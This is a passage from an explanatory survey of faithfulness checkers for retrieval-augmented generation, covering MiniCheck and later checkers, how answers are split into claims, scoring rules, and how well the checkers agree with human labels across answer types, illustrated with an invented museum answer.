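MiniCheck came within 0.6 points of GPT-4, which was among the strongest models of the time and far more expensive to run. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the comparison is now of historical interest. The evidence about training data has lasted better. AlignScore had already learned from 4.7 million examples, and training it on another 14,000, or 0.3% as many, raised its score by 2.3 points. The added examples were designed to require checking several facts across several sentences at once, so the gain supports the researchers' explanation of what earlier checkers lacked.

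The last column suggests that the synthetic data also made the default threshold of 0.5 work better. Without that data, the Flan-T5 model scored 14.8 points lower at the fixed threshold, but only 6.0 points lower with tuned thresholds. So more than half of the apparent gain came from scores falling on the right side of 0.5, and the rest from better separation of supported and unsupported claims. SummaC-Conv depends on tuning even more than AlignScore does, losing 9.2 points without it. A checker that works well at its default threshold is very useful to someone with no labelled data. Tuning the thresholds reduces MiniCheck's lead over AlignScore from 4.3 points to 2.9.

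### Checkers since the first MiniCheck

Later in 2024 Bespoke Labs released a larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. According to its model card, Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, it was trained with nearly the same recipe, using 21,000 ANLI examples and 7,000 from each of the two synthetic methods. "Llama-3.1" in the name refers to the model that generated the synthetic data. The checker itself is a retrained InternLM2.5 with 7 billion parameters. It can process documents of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces) whole, so chunking is seldom needed.

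Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives its average as 77.4%, the highest on the leaderboard at the time. That average covers eleven datasets, including RAGTruth, so it isn't directly comparable with the original MiniCheck's 74.7%. Adding RAGTruth makes a fairly small difference, though. It raised the average for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 74.1% to 74.8%. Bespoke Labs credits much of the improvement to its private method of selecting training data. That may be right, but the model is also nine times as large as the original and reads longer documents, and the model card doesn't separate these effects.

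The small checkers of 2025 did not improve on it. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters that can reason in writing before it answers. They started with 86,024 web documents, each paired with one synthetic claim, and had a large model and a very small one judge each claim and justify the verdict. They kept only the cases where the large model's verdict matched the intended label and two other models also preferred its response, then trained HalluGuard to prefer the large model's responses. HalluGuard scored 75.7%, up from 73.8% for its base model before this training. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.5%.

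In 2026 a new type of model, the decision model, took over the top of the leaderboard. According to Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026), a decision model is a language model tuned to choose among preset options and report its confidence, without writing any text. Like MiniCheck, it outputs a label and a number, but the user supplies the question and the options, so the same model can also route customer requests or sort documents. Cloudflare released one called Clef in October and offers it for download under an open licence on its *clef* page.

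| Checker | Year | Parameters | Average over 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| HalluGuard | 2025 | 4 billion | 75.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 2025 | 8 billion | 76.5% |
| nimble-v4 (Bespoke Labs) | 2026 | 9 billion | 77.8% |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 2026 | not public | 78.7% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 2026 | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 2026 | 27 billion | 79.5% |

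Hobbs and Hinson took the 2026 scores from the leaderboard in November. Among checkers with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the best score has risen by only 0.4 points in two years. The 27-billion-parameter models have added about 2 points. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found that some of the benchmark's human labels are wrong, so some of the remaining errors may be in the labels rather than the checkers' verdicts. The test labels are public, so any recent model may have seen them in training.

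Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, averaged 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.47% to 80.53%. That is nominally the best result so far, but the interval comfortably includes nimble-v4-max and Clef. (Both researchers are founders of the company that sells GauntletScore.)

GauntletScore combines the answers of several models. Two decision models read every claim, and a slower general-purpose model also reads it unless both are confident that the claim is supported. A fixed formula starts from even odds and adjusts them after each model's answer, counting evidence against a claim only if two of the models agree on it. The combination was not clearly more accurate than its strongest model, the general-purpose one. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the combination scored 80.0% and the general-purpose model alone scored 79.6%,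 a difference well within chance.

The general-purpose model and the decision models made different kinds of error. On the same sample, the general-purpose model detected 79.5% of unsupported claims, with a false-alarm rate of 20.3%, while one of the decision models detected 67.8%, with a false-alarm rate of 10.5%. Their balanced accuracies were close (79.6% and 78.7%), but the first would suit a user who wants to catch as many errors as possible, and the second a user who wants few false warnings. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) describes a similar pattern for Jev and a leading general-purpose model, which tied on accuracy but made different mistakes.

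### The museum answer, sentence by sentence

The museum answer has three sentences, and its retrieved text is short enough for any of these checkers to read whole. Suppose MiniCheck gives the following invented scores:

| Sentence | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at 10:00 from Tuesday to Sunday. | 0.98 | Supported |
| A student ticket costs 8 euros, a third less than the full price. | 0.81 | Supported |
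| All galleries are wheelchair accessible, and entry is free on the first Sunday. | 0.03 | Unsupported |

All three verdicts are right. The share of supported sentences is 2/3, or 0.67, compared with 0.6 when RAGAS counts five claims. The scores differ because the third sentence contains two errors but counts only once.

MiniCheck would label either error "unsupported", so the score of 0.03 doesn't show which part of that sentence is wrong. The developer would need to know, because the two errors need different fixes. The text says "most galleries", so "all" in the answer should be "most". It doesn't mention free Sundays, so the developer should either remove that claim or have the retriever look for a page about free entry.

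A checker can also reach the correct verdict while missing an error. If it detects the invented free Sunday but misses the change from "most" to "all", it would still reject the sentence. If the developer then deletes the free Sunday claim and runs the check again, "All galleries are wheelchair accessible" could pass, leaving in the answer the error that matters most to a wheelchair user. Conversely, if the checker fails to calculate the discount in the second sentence, it rejects the whole sentence, including the 8-euro price that the text states explicitly.

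A sentence with one false detail among six true ones can get as low a MiniCheck score as a complete invention, because the training labels had only two values. The score therefore doesn't measure how much of a sentence is wrong. In the example on its model card, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B checks two claims against a passage about students who have gathered in a library to study for final exams. It gives 0.984 to the claim that they are preparing for an examination and 0.011 to the claim that they are on vacation. Both scores are near the ends of the scale, but labelled data would be needed to check whether claims that score 0.984 are supported 98.4% of the time.

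Some newer checkers return more than a score. HalluGuard writes a justification that cites the document, which for the third sentence might point to the words "most galleries". *InFi-Check* (2026) classifies errors by type, with a separate category for material that isn't in the source, where the free Sunday would belong. On the paper's own test set, one version of its checker reached 93.5% balanced accuracy at telling errors from correct claims, against 90.0% for GPT-4o. When the task also included naming the broad type of error, the scores were 95.0% and 81.8%. The test set favours the checker because it was built around the checker's own categories, but the result suggests that a model can be good at detecting an error and much worse at identifying its type.

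*MiniCheck* also points out that a model can reliably explain an error in writing only if it has found the error. The paper's more immediate suggestion is to split the sentence and check each fact separately. Splitting did not make MiniCheck more accurate on the benchmark, but it would give separate verdicts on "all galleries" and the free Sunday.

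## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

The museum answer's score depends on how the answer is split, even when every verdict is right. The score is 2/3 by sentence, 3/5 by claim, and 4/6 if the opening hour and the opening days count as separate claims.

### Fractional and strict scores

The main alternative to these fractional scores is a strict rule like DataRobot's, under which an answer passes only if the text supports everything in it. Under this rule, the museum answer fails with all three splits. The result can't depend on how finely the answer is split, as long as the splitter drops nothing and the verdicts are right.

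Under the strict rule, a single false alarm fails a good answer, and the risk of one grows with the number of claims, so the rule suits sentences better than long answers. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) applies it to sentences and short passages but uses a softer rule for whole responses. A response passes if the harmonic mean of the checker's probabilities (the number of claims divided by the sum of 1/p) is above 0.5.

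Low probabilities pull a harmonic mean down sharply, so a small change in one low score can decide whether a response passes. If 29 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.03, the mean is 0.47 and the response fails. If the low score is 0.05 instead, the mean is 0.59 and the response passes.

Another option is to give the more important claims more weight. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, score answers to veterinary questions this way. A language model rates each claim from 1 to 5 for the harm it could do if it were wrong, and the score is

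$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^{2.426}\, v_i}{\sum_i w_i^{2.426}}$$

where $w_i$ is the harm rating and $v_i$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. With this exponent, claims rated 5 carry half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. Suppose the museum's accessibility claim gets a 4, the opening hours a 3, the student price and the free Sunday a 2 each, and the discount a 1. The score falls from 0.60 to 0.38, mainly because of the error about the galleries.

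It isn't clear that the weights improve the score. Veterinary experts agreed less about harm than about support (0.46 against 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance). With the judge that matched the experts best, ignoring harm slightly raised the correlation with the experts' weighted scores, from 0.76 to 0.77. The weights did help when the researchers added up the unsupported harm in a passage without dividing by the total, raising the correlation from 0.67 to 0.74.

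### How splitting goes wrong

All these rules assume that the claims represent the answer fairly. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, classify the ways in which they may not. These invented examples illustrate the main faults:

| Fault | Wording of the answer | Result of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | Entry is free for students on Fridays. | Entry is free for students. |
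| Unresolved pronoun | The café is on the roof. It closes at 17:00. | It closes at 17:00. |
| Repeated claim | A student ticket costs 8 euros. | A student ticket costs 8 euros. Students pay 8 euros. |
| Omitted claim | All galleries are accessible, and the first Sunday is free. | All galleries are accessible. |
| Content the answer never stated | If the lift is out of order, staff can help. | The lift is out of order. |
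| Advice treated as a fact | Book ahead in summer. | Visitors book ahead in summer. |
| Question treated as a fact | Are you bringing children? | The visitor is bringing children. |

A splitter can make several errors on one sentence. In a real example from Huang and colleagues, a medical answer said that if some tests were rare or uncommon, "they may recommend that you see a specialist". The splitter returned "The tests are rare", which the answer never stated. It also returned the recommendation without its condition and without specifying who "they" were.

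The researchers compared their own splitter, MedScore, with FActScore and VeriScore on 300 medical answers. A language model had produced the answers by expanding doctors' replies from a Reddit forum, with instructions not to change the recommendations. The doctor's original reply should therefore have supported most of each answer. FActScore, a 2023 metric designed for biographies, breaks sentences into single facts. VeriScore extracts only claims it considers verifiable. MedScore uses a prompt written for medical advice. Two annotators also checked the claims from three of the answers by hand.

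| Splitter | Claims per answer | Valid claims in the hand check | Score against the doctor's original |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 14 of 75 | 80.9% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 28 of 39 | 93.4% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 9 of 10 | 94.4% |

VeriScore's score is high partly because it found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers, and the researchers left those answers out of its average. FActScore's score is low largely because of faulty claims, though three answers are too few to estimate fault rates precisely.

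Some claims the annotators rejected would still matter in RAG. They counted "I spoke to your doctor" as unverifiable because no medical reference work could confirm it. A faithfulness metric should keep this claim, since an assistant that invents such a conversation has made an unsupported claim, but it can leave out expressions of sympathy.

The choice of splitter made less difference for biographies. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) tested several splitters on the same biographies, written by 12 language models about 500 people. One prompt produced 20.2 claims per biography and another 43.5, yet both led to an average score of 33.0%. No splitter that prompted a language model to find the claims led to a score above 35.3%. A splitter that relied on grammatical analysis led to a score of only 24.1%. It turned a mention of "civil rights" into the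 claim "Rights are civil", and 14% of its claims had no support in the sentences they came from. So the number of claims matters less than their quality, and a prompt that works on biographies can fail on conversational advice.

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that isn't supported by the sentence it came from. This is another entailment check, with the answer's sentence in place of the document. It should remove "The lift is out of order" and also "Entry is free for students", which is broader than the original. With the FActScore prompt, filtering raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%, because claims introduced by the splitter no longer counted against the biographies. The filter can't restore omitted claims or remove repeated ones.

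More recent results are encouraging. Kartáč and colleagues examined 120 passages, most of them about a sentence long, that Gemini 3 Flash had split into claims with the preceding text in its prompt. They found problems in 11. Five claims had shifted slightly in meaning, three passages needed further splitting, two had unresolved references and one had produced uninformative claims. They found no invented or missing information. Correcting the 11 splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120 passages. This hardly affects a system's average score, but a change of 0.07 could move a single passage across a pass mark.

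### Whether splitting makes the verdicts more accurate

A good split shows which part of a sentence is wrong. It doesn't follow that the checker will judge the sentence better. *MiniCheck* tested this in 2024 by splitting the sentences in its benchmark, typically into two to four facts each, and calling a sentence supported only if all its facts were. The figures are average balanced accuracy:

| Checker | Whole sentence | Split into facts |
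|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% | 58.8% |

Splitting answers into claims raised GPT-4's accuracy by an average of 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, while multiplying the time and cost of checking by two to four. The researchers advised against splitting unless it clearly improved accuracy. The changes were larger on some types of text, with GPT-4 gaining 5.6 points on answers from AI search engines and losing 2.8 on Wikipedia sentences.

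The strict rule helps to explain why splitting can hurt. Suppose that the rates from the invented table of 200 claims (60% detection, 5% false alarms, 77.5% balanced accuracy) hold for claims of any length, and that each sentence is split into three claims, exactly one of which is unsupported in each bad sentence. If the errors are independent, the detection rate rises to 64%, because the checker may also reject a bad sentence by wrongly flagging a supported claim. But the false-alarm rate rises to 14%, and balanced accuracy falls to 74.8%. For splitting to improve balanced accuracy, the checker has to judge short claims better than long ones. With a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 2% on the short claims, balanced accuracy would rise to 82.7%.

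Checkers differ in the size of claim they handle best. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) built claims containing 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 facts and measured each checker's confidence, defined as the gap between its probabilities for "true" and "false". Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, working from retrieved passages, was most confident with one fact per claim, while a smaller model fine-tuned for fact-checking was most confident with four.

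Lu and colleagues then trained a small model to decide when to stop splitting, using the checker's confidence as the reward. On claims from Perplexity's search engine with two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points over existing splitters. On claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose but accuracy didn't. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, accuracy with retrieved passages was 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for the other splitters. These are raw accuracies, and several of the other splitters scored exactly 83.5% under different conditions, which suggests that the checker was giving every claim the same verdict. It is therefore risky to choose claim size by the checker's confidence without also testing accuracy on labelled examples.

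Magomere and colleagues trained a splitter using a checklist for good claims and feedback from Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Under the checklist, each claim should be verifiable, follow from its sentence and make sense alone, and the claims together should cover everything verifiable in the sentence. Their splitter produced about 2.4 claims per sentence, while the FActScore prompt produced about 11, including trivial ones such as that a date is a date. Balanced accuracy averaged 71.4% over six test settings with their splitter and 64.3% with the FActScore prompt.

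Splitting too little also gave poor results. The method of Lu and colleagues left long chatbot responses almost whole, at 1.7 claims each, and detected only 8% of the unsupported ones. The new splitter made about 31 claims per response and detected 50%. The two methods used different checkers, which may explain part of the difference.

These gains are consistent with the MiniCheck result. *MiniCheck* compared splitting a sentence with leaving it whole, while Lu and colleagues and Magomere and colleagues mainly compared different ways of splitting, so their results show that some ways work better than others. Magomere and colleagues also searched for new evidence for each claim. MiniCheck used the same document before and after the split, so splitting could help only by making the verdict easier, and the model was already trained to check several facts at once.

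Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, separated the effect of evidence from the effect of splitting. They took 399 complicated rumours from Twitter, split them into 1,169 smaller claims, and had annotators label each one and mark the sentences in news articles that settled it. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour was true:

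| Material given to the model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all its evidence | 60.7% |
| Smaller claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 61.2% |
| Smaller claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 65.6% |
| Smaller claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 62.2% |

Repeating the same evidence for every claim gained almost nothing, even with the correct labels. Matching the evidence to each claim gained 4.9 points, but over two thirds of that gain disappeared without the labels, which a real system wouldn't have. On a second collection of claims, splitting with repeated evidence and no labels lowered balanced accuracy from 74.5% to 71.2%.

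A faithfulness check in RAG usually resembles the repeated-evidence case, because the checker reads the same full set of retrieved text for every claim. Splitting the answer is then worth doing to locate errors, but it probably won't make the verdicts much more accurate.

### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. For example, "It closes at 17:00" might become "The museum's café closes at 17:00". When Huang and colleagues checked claims by hand, 21 of the 75 from FActScore needed this rewriting, compared with none from MedScore, whose prompt includes the context of each sentence.

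*MiniCheck* tested the step on seven of its datasets. GPT-4 read the preceding sentences and rewrote claims that depended on them, changing 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. With GPT-4 as the checker, average balanced accuracy stayed at 75.3%, while with MiniCheck it fell from 74.7% to 74.1%. The researchers suggest that the checkers could usually guess what a pronoun meant because each claim came with a document on the same subject. For example, "It closes at 17:00" is clear enough if the only closing time in the document is the café's.

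Results again varied around the average. GPT-4's accuracy as a checker rose from 83.1% to 86.4% on long answers to everyday questions, where it had rewritten 57% of the claims. Rewriting can also introduce errors. If the model replaces "it" with "the museum" when "it" referred to the café, a correct statement becomes false.

The step matters more when the claim is used as a search query, since a search for "It closes at 17:00" could return any building's closing time. It also matters when the retrieved text covers several similar things. If one passage describes the museum and another its café, a checker that takes the best match could support the claim with the wrong passage.

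### Choosing the unit

The sentence is the best unit to start with when the retrieved text is fixed and the checker can handle several facts at once. Checking whole sentences requires fewer verdicts and avoids most splitting errors, though a sentence that relies on an earlier one may still need rewriting. Splitting sentences into claims is worth the extra work if someone has to repair the sentences that fail, if the metric has to be a share of claims, or if the system will search for separate evidence on each claim.

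A claim should be the smallest statement that a reader could act on by itself, with its conditions attached. "Entry is free for students on Fridays" is one claim, while "The museum opens at 10:00 and students pay 8 euros" is two. A comparison of two RAG systems should use the same splitter, model and prompt for both, or part of the difference in their scores may come from the splitting.

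## Agreement with human judgement on different types of answer

A faithfulness metric can agree closely with human judgement on one type of answer and do barely better than chance on another. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, made the broadest comparison, running five checkers on LLM-AggreFact, the collection of human-labelled claims released with MiniCheck. They used its validation portion and split RAGTruth into its four original parts, which involve different tasks, for a total of 14 datasets.

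The five checkers all date from 2024. Two were prompted OpenAI models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo. The other three were versions of MiniCheck: Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, one built on Flan-T5, and a smaller one built on AlignScore.

### Similar averages, different errors

GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had almost the same average balanced accuracy, 76.9% and 76.7%, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap, which is the number of claims both checkers flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged. It was below 50% on five datasets and below 65% on nine. If each checker flags 100 claims, an overlap of 50% means that they have 67 in common. Two developers reading the flagged claims to diagnose a RAG system could reach different conclusions depending on which checker they used. The overlap tended to be lower where fewer than a quarter of the claims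 were unsupported, as is usual in a working system.

Checkers with the same balanced accuracy can also differ in how many misses and false alarms they produce. For each of these two checkers, accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported claims differed by more than 20 points on seven of the 14 datasets. They were usually better at accepting supported claims than at catching unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson's 2026 results show the same trade-off in newer models.

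### Short factual answers

FactCheck-GPT consists of single facts from ChatGPT's answers, paired with evidence that a search found afterwards. Human annotators judged 82.7% of the facts in the validation portion unsupported. GPT-4-turbo reached a balanced accuracy of 80.0% on them, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B reached 77.7%.

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B detected 90.7% of the unsupported facts but also flagged 35.3% of the supported ones. It flagged 81.1% of all the facts, close to the 82.7% that annotators judged unsupported, because its false alarms nearly offset its misses. Comparing only these two totals would make the checker seem nearly perfect.

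FactCheck-GPT differs from ordinary RAG because ChatGPT wrote those answers without seeing the evidence. Rehman and colleagues' test of ragR is closer to ordinary RAG. They asked 30 questions about each of three texts: an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief on social media, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o-mini answered from five retrieved passages, split its answers into 383 statements and judged whether the passages supported each one. Two people judged the same statements without seeing each other's verdicts or the model's.

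The annotators agreed with each other on 95–96% of the statements, and the model agreed with them on slightly fewer, 90–93%. But kappa was 0.60 to 0.75 between the annotators, and 0.26, −0.01 and 0.30 between the model and the annotators. Rehman and colleagues attribute the low values to the rarity of unsupported statements. They also report Gwet's AC1, which is calculated with a lower estimate of chance agreement when one label dominates and so stays close to raw agreement. AC1 between the model and the annotators was 0.89 to 0.93.

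These coefficients are enough to work out roughly how many statements each side flagged:

| Text | Statements | Flagged by each annotator, on average | Flagged by the model | Flagged by both | Model's raw agreement | Raw agreement if everything is approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 131 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 90% | 94% |
| Policy brief | 175 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 93% | 94% |
| *Alice* | 77 | 6 or 7 | 5 | 2 | 90% | 92% |

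The model caught about 5 of the 25 or so statements that an annotator considered unsupported. On all three texts, a rule that approved everything would have agreed with people slightly more often than the model did. The annotators mostly flagged the same statements. In the policy brief, they had about 7 of their 11 flagged statements in common.

The rarity of unsupported statements only partly explains the low kappas. If the model had caught 60% of them with the same number of false alarms, its kappa over the three texts would have been about 0.55. Rehman and colleagues conclude that their judge closely reproduces human judgement. That is fair for average scores, which were within 0.09 of the human averages on each text, but the test gives little reason to trust the judge to find errors. The detection rate of about 20% is uncertain because there were only 25 unsupported statements, and its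 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 39%. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a current one may well do better.

### Multi-hop answers

A multi-hop question needs facts from more than one place. To answer "Is the museum older than the town hall?", a system might need one page about each building.

The closest dataset in LLM-AggreFact is REVEAL, which contains reasoning steps written by three older language models. In 2024 *MiniCheck* reported that its Flan-T5 checker reached a balanced accuracy of 86.2% on REVEAL, the checker's best result on any of the ten original datasets, compared with 87.8% for GPT-4. In Godbole and Jia's later test, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B reached 89.5%.

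These scores are high, but REVEAL may not test much multi-hop checking, because each step has its own label and a checker doesn't have to follow the whole chain. The simpler version of SummaC, which compares one document sentence with one claim at a time, scored 85.3%. That would be very unlikely if many steps needed evidence from several sentences.

The evidence also came from a search run after the models had written their reasoning, and 77% of the steps are unsupported. Many may be unsupported because the evidence is about something else, which is easier to notice than a step that has "all" where the evidence has "most". *MiniCheck* acknowledges that none of its datasets requires a checker to combine evidence from distant parts of a document or from several documents.

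*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tested RAGAS on 50 answers. Of these, 18 came from MuSiQue and 15 from HotpotQA, two collections of multi-hop questions. The other 17 came from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension collection in which each question either can be answered from one paragraph or has no answer. Two people experienced in evaluating RAG scored each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and so did RAGAS with GPT-5.1 as its judge.

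| | The two experts | First expert and RAGAS | Second expert and RAGAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Scores within 0.1 of each other | 80% | 54% | not reported |
| Scores within 0.2 of each other | 96% | 86% | not reported |

This is a much better result than ragR's. RAGAS and the first expert almost always agreed on whether an answer scored above or below 0.5, with a kappa of 0.92. The average scores were also close, at 0.76 for RAGAS and 0.75 and 0.70 for the experts. But nearly half of the individual RAGAS scores differed from the first expert's by more than 0.1. The Kendall correlations between RAGAS and the experts were also well below the one between the experts themselves, so RAGAS ranked the answers less reliably than a second expert would.

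The correlations pool all three collections, so they don't show whether RAGAS did worse on the multi-hop questions than on the single-paragraph ones. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.72 to 0.90. Levy and colleagues, who used RAGAS to compare 122 versions of a RAG system, acknowledge that 50 answers are too few to show that it ranks those versions correctly.

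### Long-form answers

LLM-AggreFact has four sets of longer answers, and the checkers' results vary widely between them. On LFQA, which contains long answers to everyday questions, MiniCheck scored 85.2% in 2024 and GPT-4 scored 83.1%. On ClaimVerify, which contains answers from the AI search engines Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, MiniCheck scored 74.6% and GPT-4 67.6%. On ExpertQA, where specialists wrote the questions and GPT-4 or Bing Chat answered them, MiniCheck scored 59.0% and GPT-4 59.2%.

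All 18 checkers in the 2024 comparison did poorly on ExpertQA, scoring between 52.2% and 60.0%, compared with 61.8% to 85.2% on LFQA. Stronger models helped a great deal with everyday questions but made hardly any difference on expert ones. The difficulty probably lies partly in how ExpertQA's labels relate to the documents, because the strongest models should have pulled ahead if the claims were just harder to read.

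One possible cause is specialist knowledge. Suppose a conservator asks whether an oak panel painting can hang in a gallery at 35% relative humidity. The retrieved page gives a minimum of 45% for "hygroscopic supports", and the answer is that the gallery is too dry for the painting. A reader who knows that oak absorbs moisture would call this supported. A checker, or a reader from another field, might not recognise oak as a hygroscopic support. Conversely, if an answer slightly misuses a technical term, a specialist would notice, but the claim would look well supported to anyone else.

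Annotators may also have had more information than the checkers. Godbole and Jia cite an earlier error analysis by Li and colleagues, which found that differences between the information available to people and to the checker were a major source of checkers' errors. If an annotator could read a whole web page and the checker was given only an extract, the checker could give the right verdict on its extract and still disagree with the label. Some labels may also be wrong. The published results don't separate these causes of disagreement.

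GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored almost the same on ExpertQA in Godbole and Jia's test, but with their error rates nearly reversed:

| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims detected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 68.5% | 53.1% | 60.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 53.2% | 66.8% | 60.0% |

In the test portion of ExpertQA, 20% of the claims are unsupported. At these error rates, GPT-4-turbo would flag 36% of all claims and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would flag 51%. About 70% or more of each checker's flags would be wrong. Neither checker would be much use for warning specialists, and both would greatly overstate how often the system makes unsupported claims.

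The fourth set is the question-answering part of RAGTruth, which takes its questions from MS MARCO, a collection of search-engine queries. Six models wrote the answers: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Of the 14 datasets, this is probably the closest to an ordinary RAG product. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B both scored 78.0%.

That balanced accuracy is respectable, but Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B wrongly flagged 18.8% of the supported claims, and most claims in RAGTruth are supported. For each model, Godbole and Jia compared the share of claims that the checker flagged with the share that people had marked as unsupported. The two shares differed by an average of 14.4 percentage points on these answers, but by only 3 to 4 points on RAGTruth's news summaries.

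### Summaries of news and dialogue

People have been labelling summaries for longer than any other type of answer. The two AggreFact datasets contain news summaries by older models such as BART and PEGASUS. In 2024, MiniCheck scored 69.9% on the CNN summaries and 74.3% on the one-sentence XSum summaries.

The error rates behind such scores can be uneven. In Godbole and Jia's test, GPT-4-turbo detected only 28.8% of the unsupported CNN summaries but wrongly flagged just 2.2% of the supported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B detected 30.5% of the unsupported summaries. Part of the reason may be that the CNN set treats each whole summary, 3.2 sentences on average, as one claim, so a single wrong detail makes an otherwise accurate summary unsupported. Heavy copying from the article may also make the error harder to detect.

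The TofuEval datasets contain summaries of interviews (MediaSum) and council meetings (MeetingBank), each focused on a particular topic. Six models wrote them, including GPT-3.5-turbo. On the MediaSum interviews, GPT-4-turbo and the smaller MiniCheck built on AlignScore had almost identical balanced accuracies, 68.5% and 68.8%. Their estimates of how often the six models went wrong could hardly have been more different:

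| MediaSum, range over the six models | People | GPT-4-turbo | Smaller MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that are unsupported | 19–20% | 6–13% | 30–36% |
| Summaries with any unsupported sentence | 38–49% | 19–27% | 59–79% |

The models would appear to need little improvement under one checker and to be failing badly under the other. The differences are larger for summaries than for single sentences because one flagged sentence is enough to fail the whole summary.

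On MediaSum, GPT-4-turbo also reported a significant difference in 5 of the 15 pairs of the six models, while the human labels showed none. Across the datasets with enough models to compare, GPT-4-turbo wrongly reported or missed a significant difference in 26% of pairs, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B did so in 20%. But no checker rated a model significantly better than another when the human labels showed it was significantly worse.

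RAGTruth's summaries are easier for these checkers. On its two sets of news summaries, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B detected 58% to 66% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged only 5% to 7% of the supported ones. Their balanced accuracies ranged from 76% to 81%.

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) got far lower scores by choosing difficult summaries. They ran five popular detectors on summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least 7 of the 10 summaries. After they removed unsuitable passages, 75 were left, with 750 summaries.

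Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the doubtful words in each summary. At least two annotators read each batch, first independently and then together. Agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance, because even specialists overlooked errors. It rose considerably after discussion.

RAGAS with GPT-4o was the best of the detectors Bao and colleagues tested, with 62.3% balanced accuracy. GPT-4o with a simple prompt about the whole summary scored 56.2%, and the three MiniCheck models scored between 50.1% and 55.2%. Bao and colleagues suggest that RAGAS may do better because it checks one claim at a time. TruLens, which also splits the summary before checking it, scored 61.1%. But the comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-4o with the simple prompt, because it was one of the five detectors used to choose the difficult cases and RAGAS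 wasn't.

FaithBench also defines an error differently from most faithfulness metrics. Its annotators labelled some additions "benign", meaning that the passage doesn't support them but common knowledge or reasoning does. Bao and colleagues put summaries with only benign additions in the same class as fully consistent ones, and these summaries make up about 30% of that class. A checker that flagged every unsupported statement, including the benign ones, would therefore score only about 85%. This may have lowered the score of a strict checker like MiniCheck, but it can't explain scores near 50%.

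### Text written from structured data

For one part of RAGTruth, the same six models that answered the MS MARCO questions wrote text about businesses on the review site Yelp. They worked from structured data, with named fields and values for details such as opening hours or whether a restaurant takes reservations.

| Checker | Unsupported claims detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
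| GPT-4-turbo | 76.9% | 7.4% | 84.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 82.4% | 19.2% | 81.6% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 90.9% | 50.5% | 70.2% |

GPT-4-turbo did better here than on any of the news summaries. MiniCheck caught the most errors, but it also rejected half of the supported claims. It was trained mainly on prose, so it may not recognise that a field such as "wheelchair accessible: true" supports a full sentence. It also reads long sources in pieces, which probably contributes to the problem. When Godbole and Jia split Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's sources into chunks of about 500 words, its false-alarm rate on this dataset rose from 19.2% to 27.9%.

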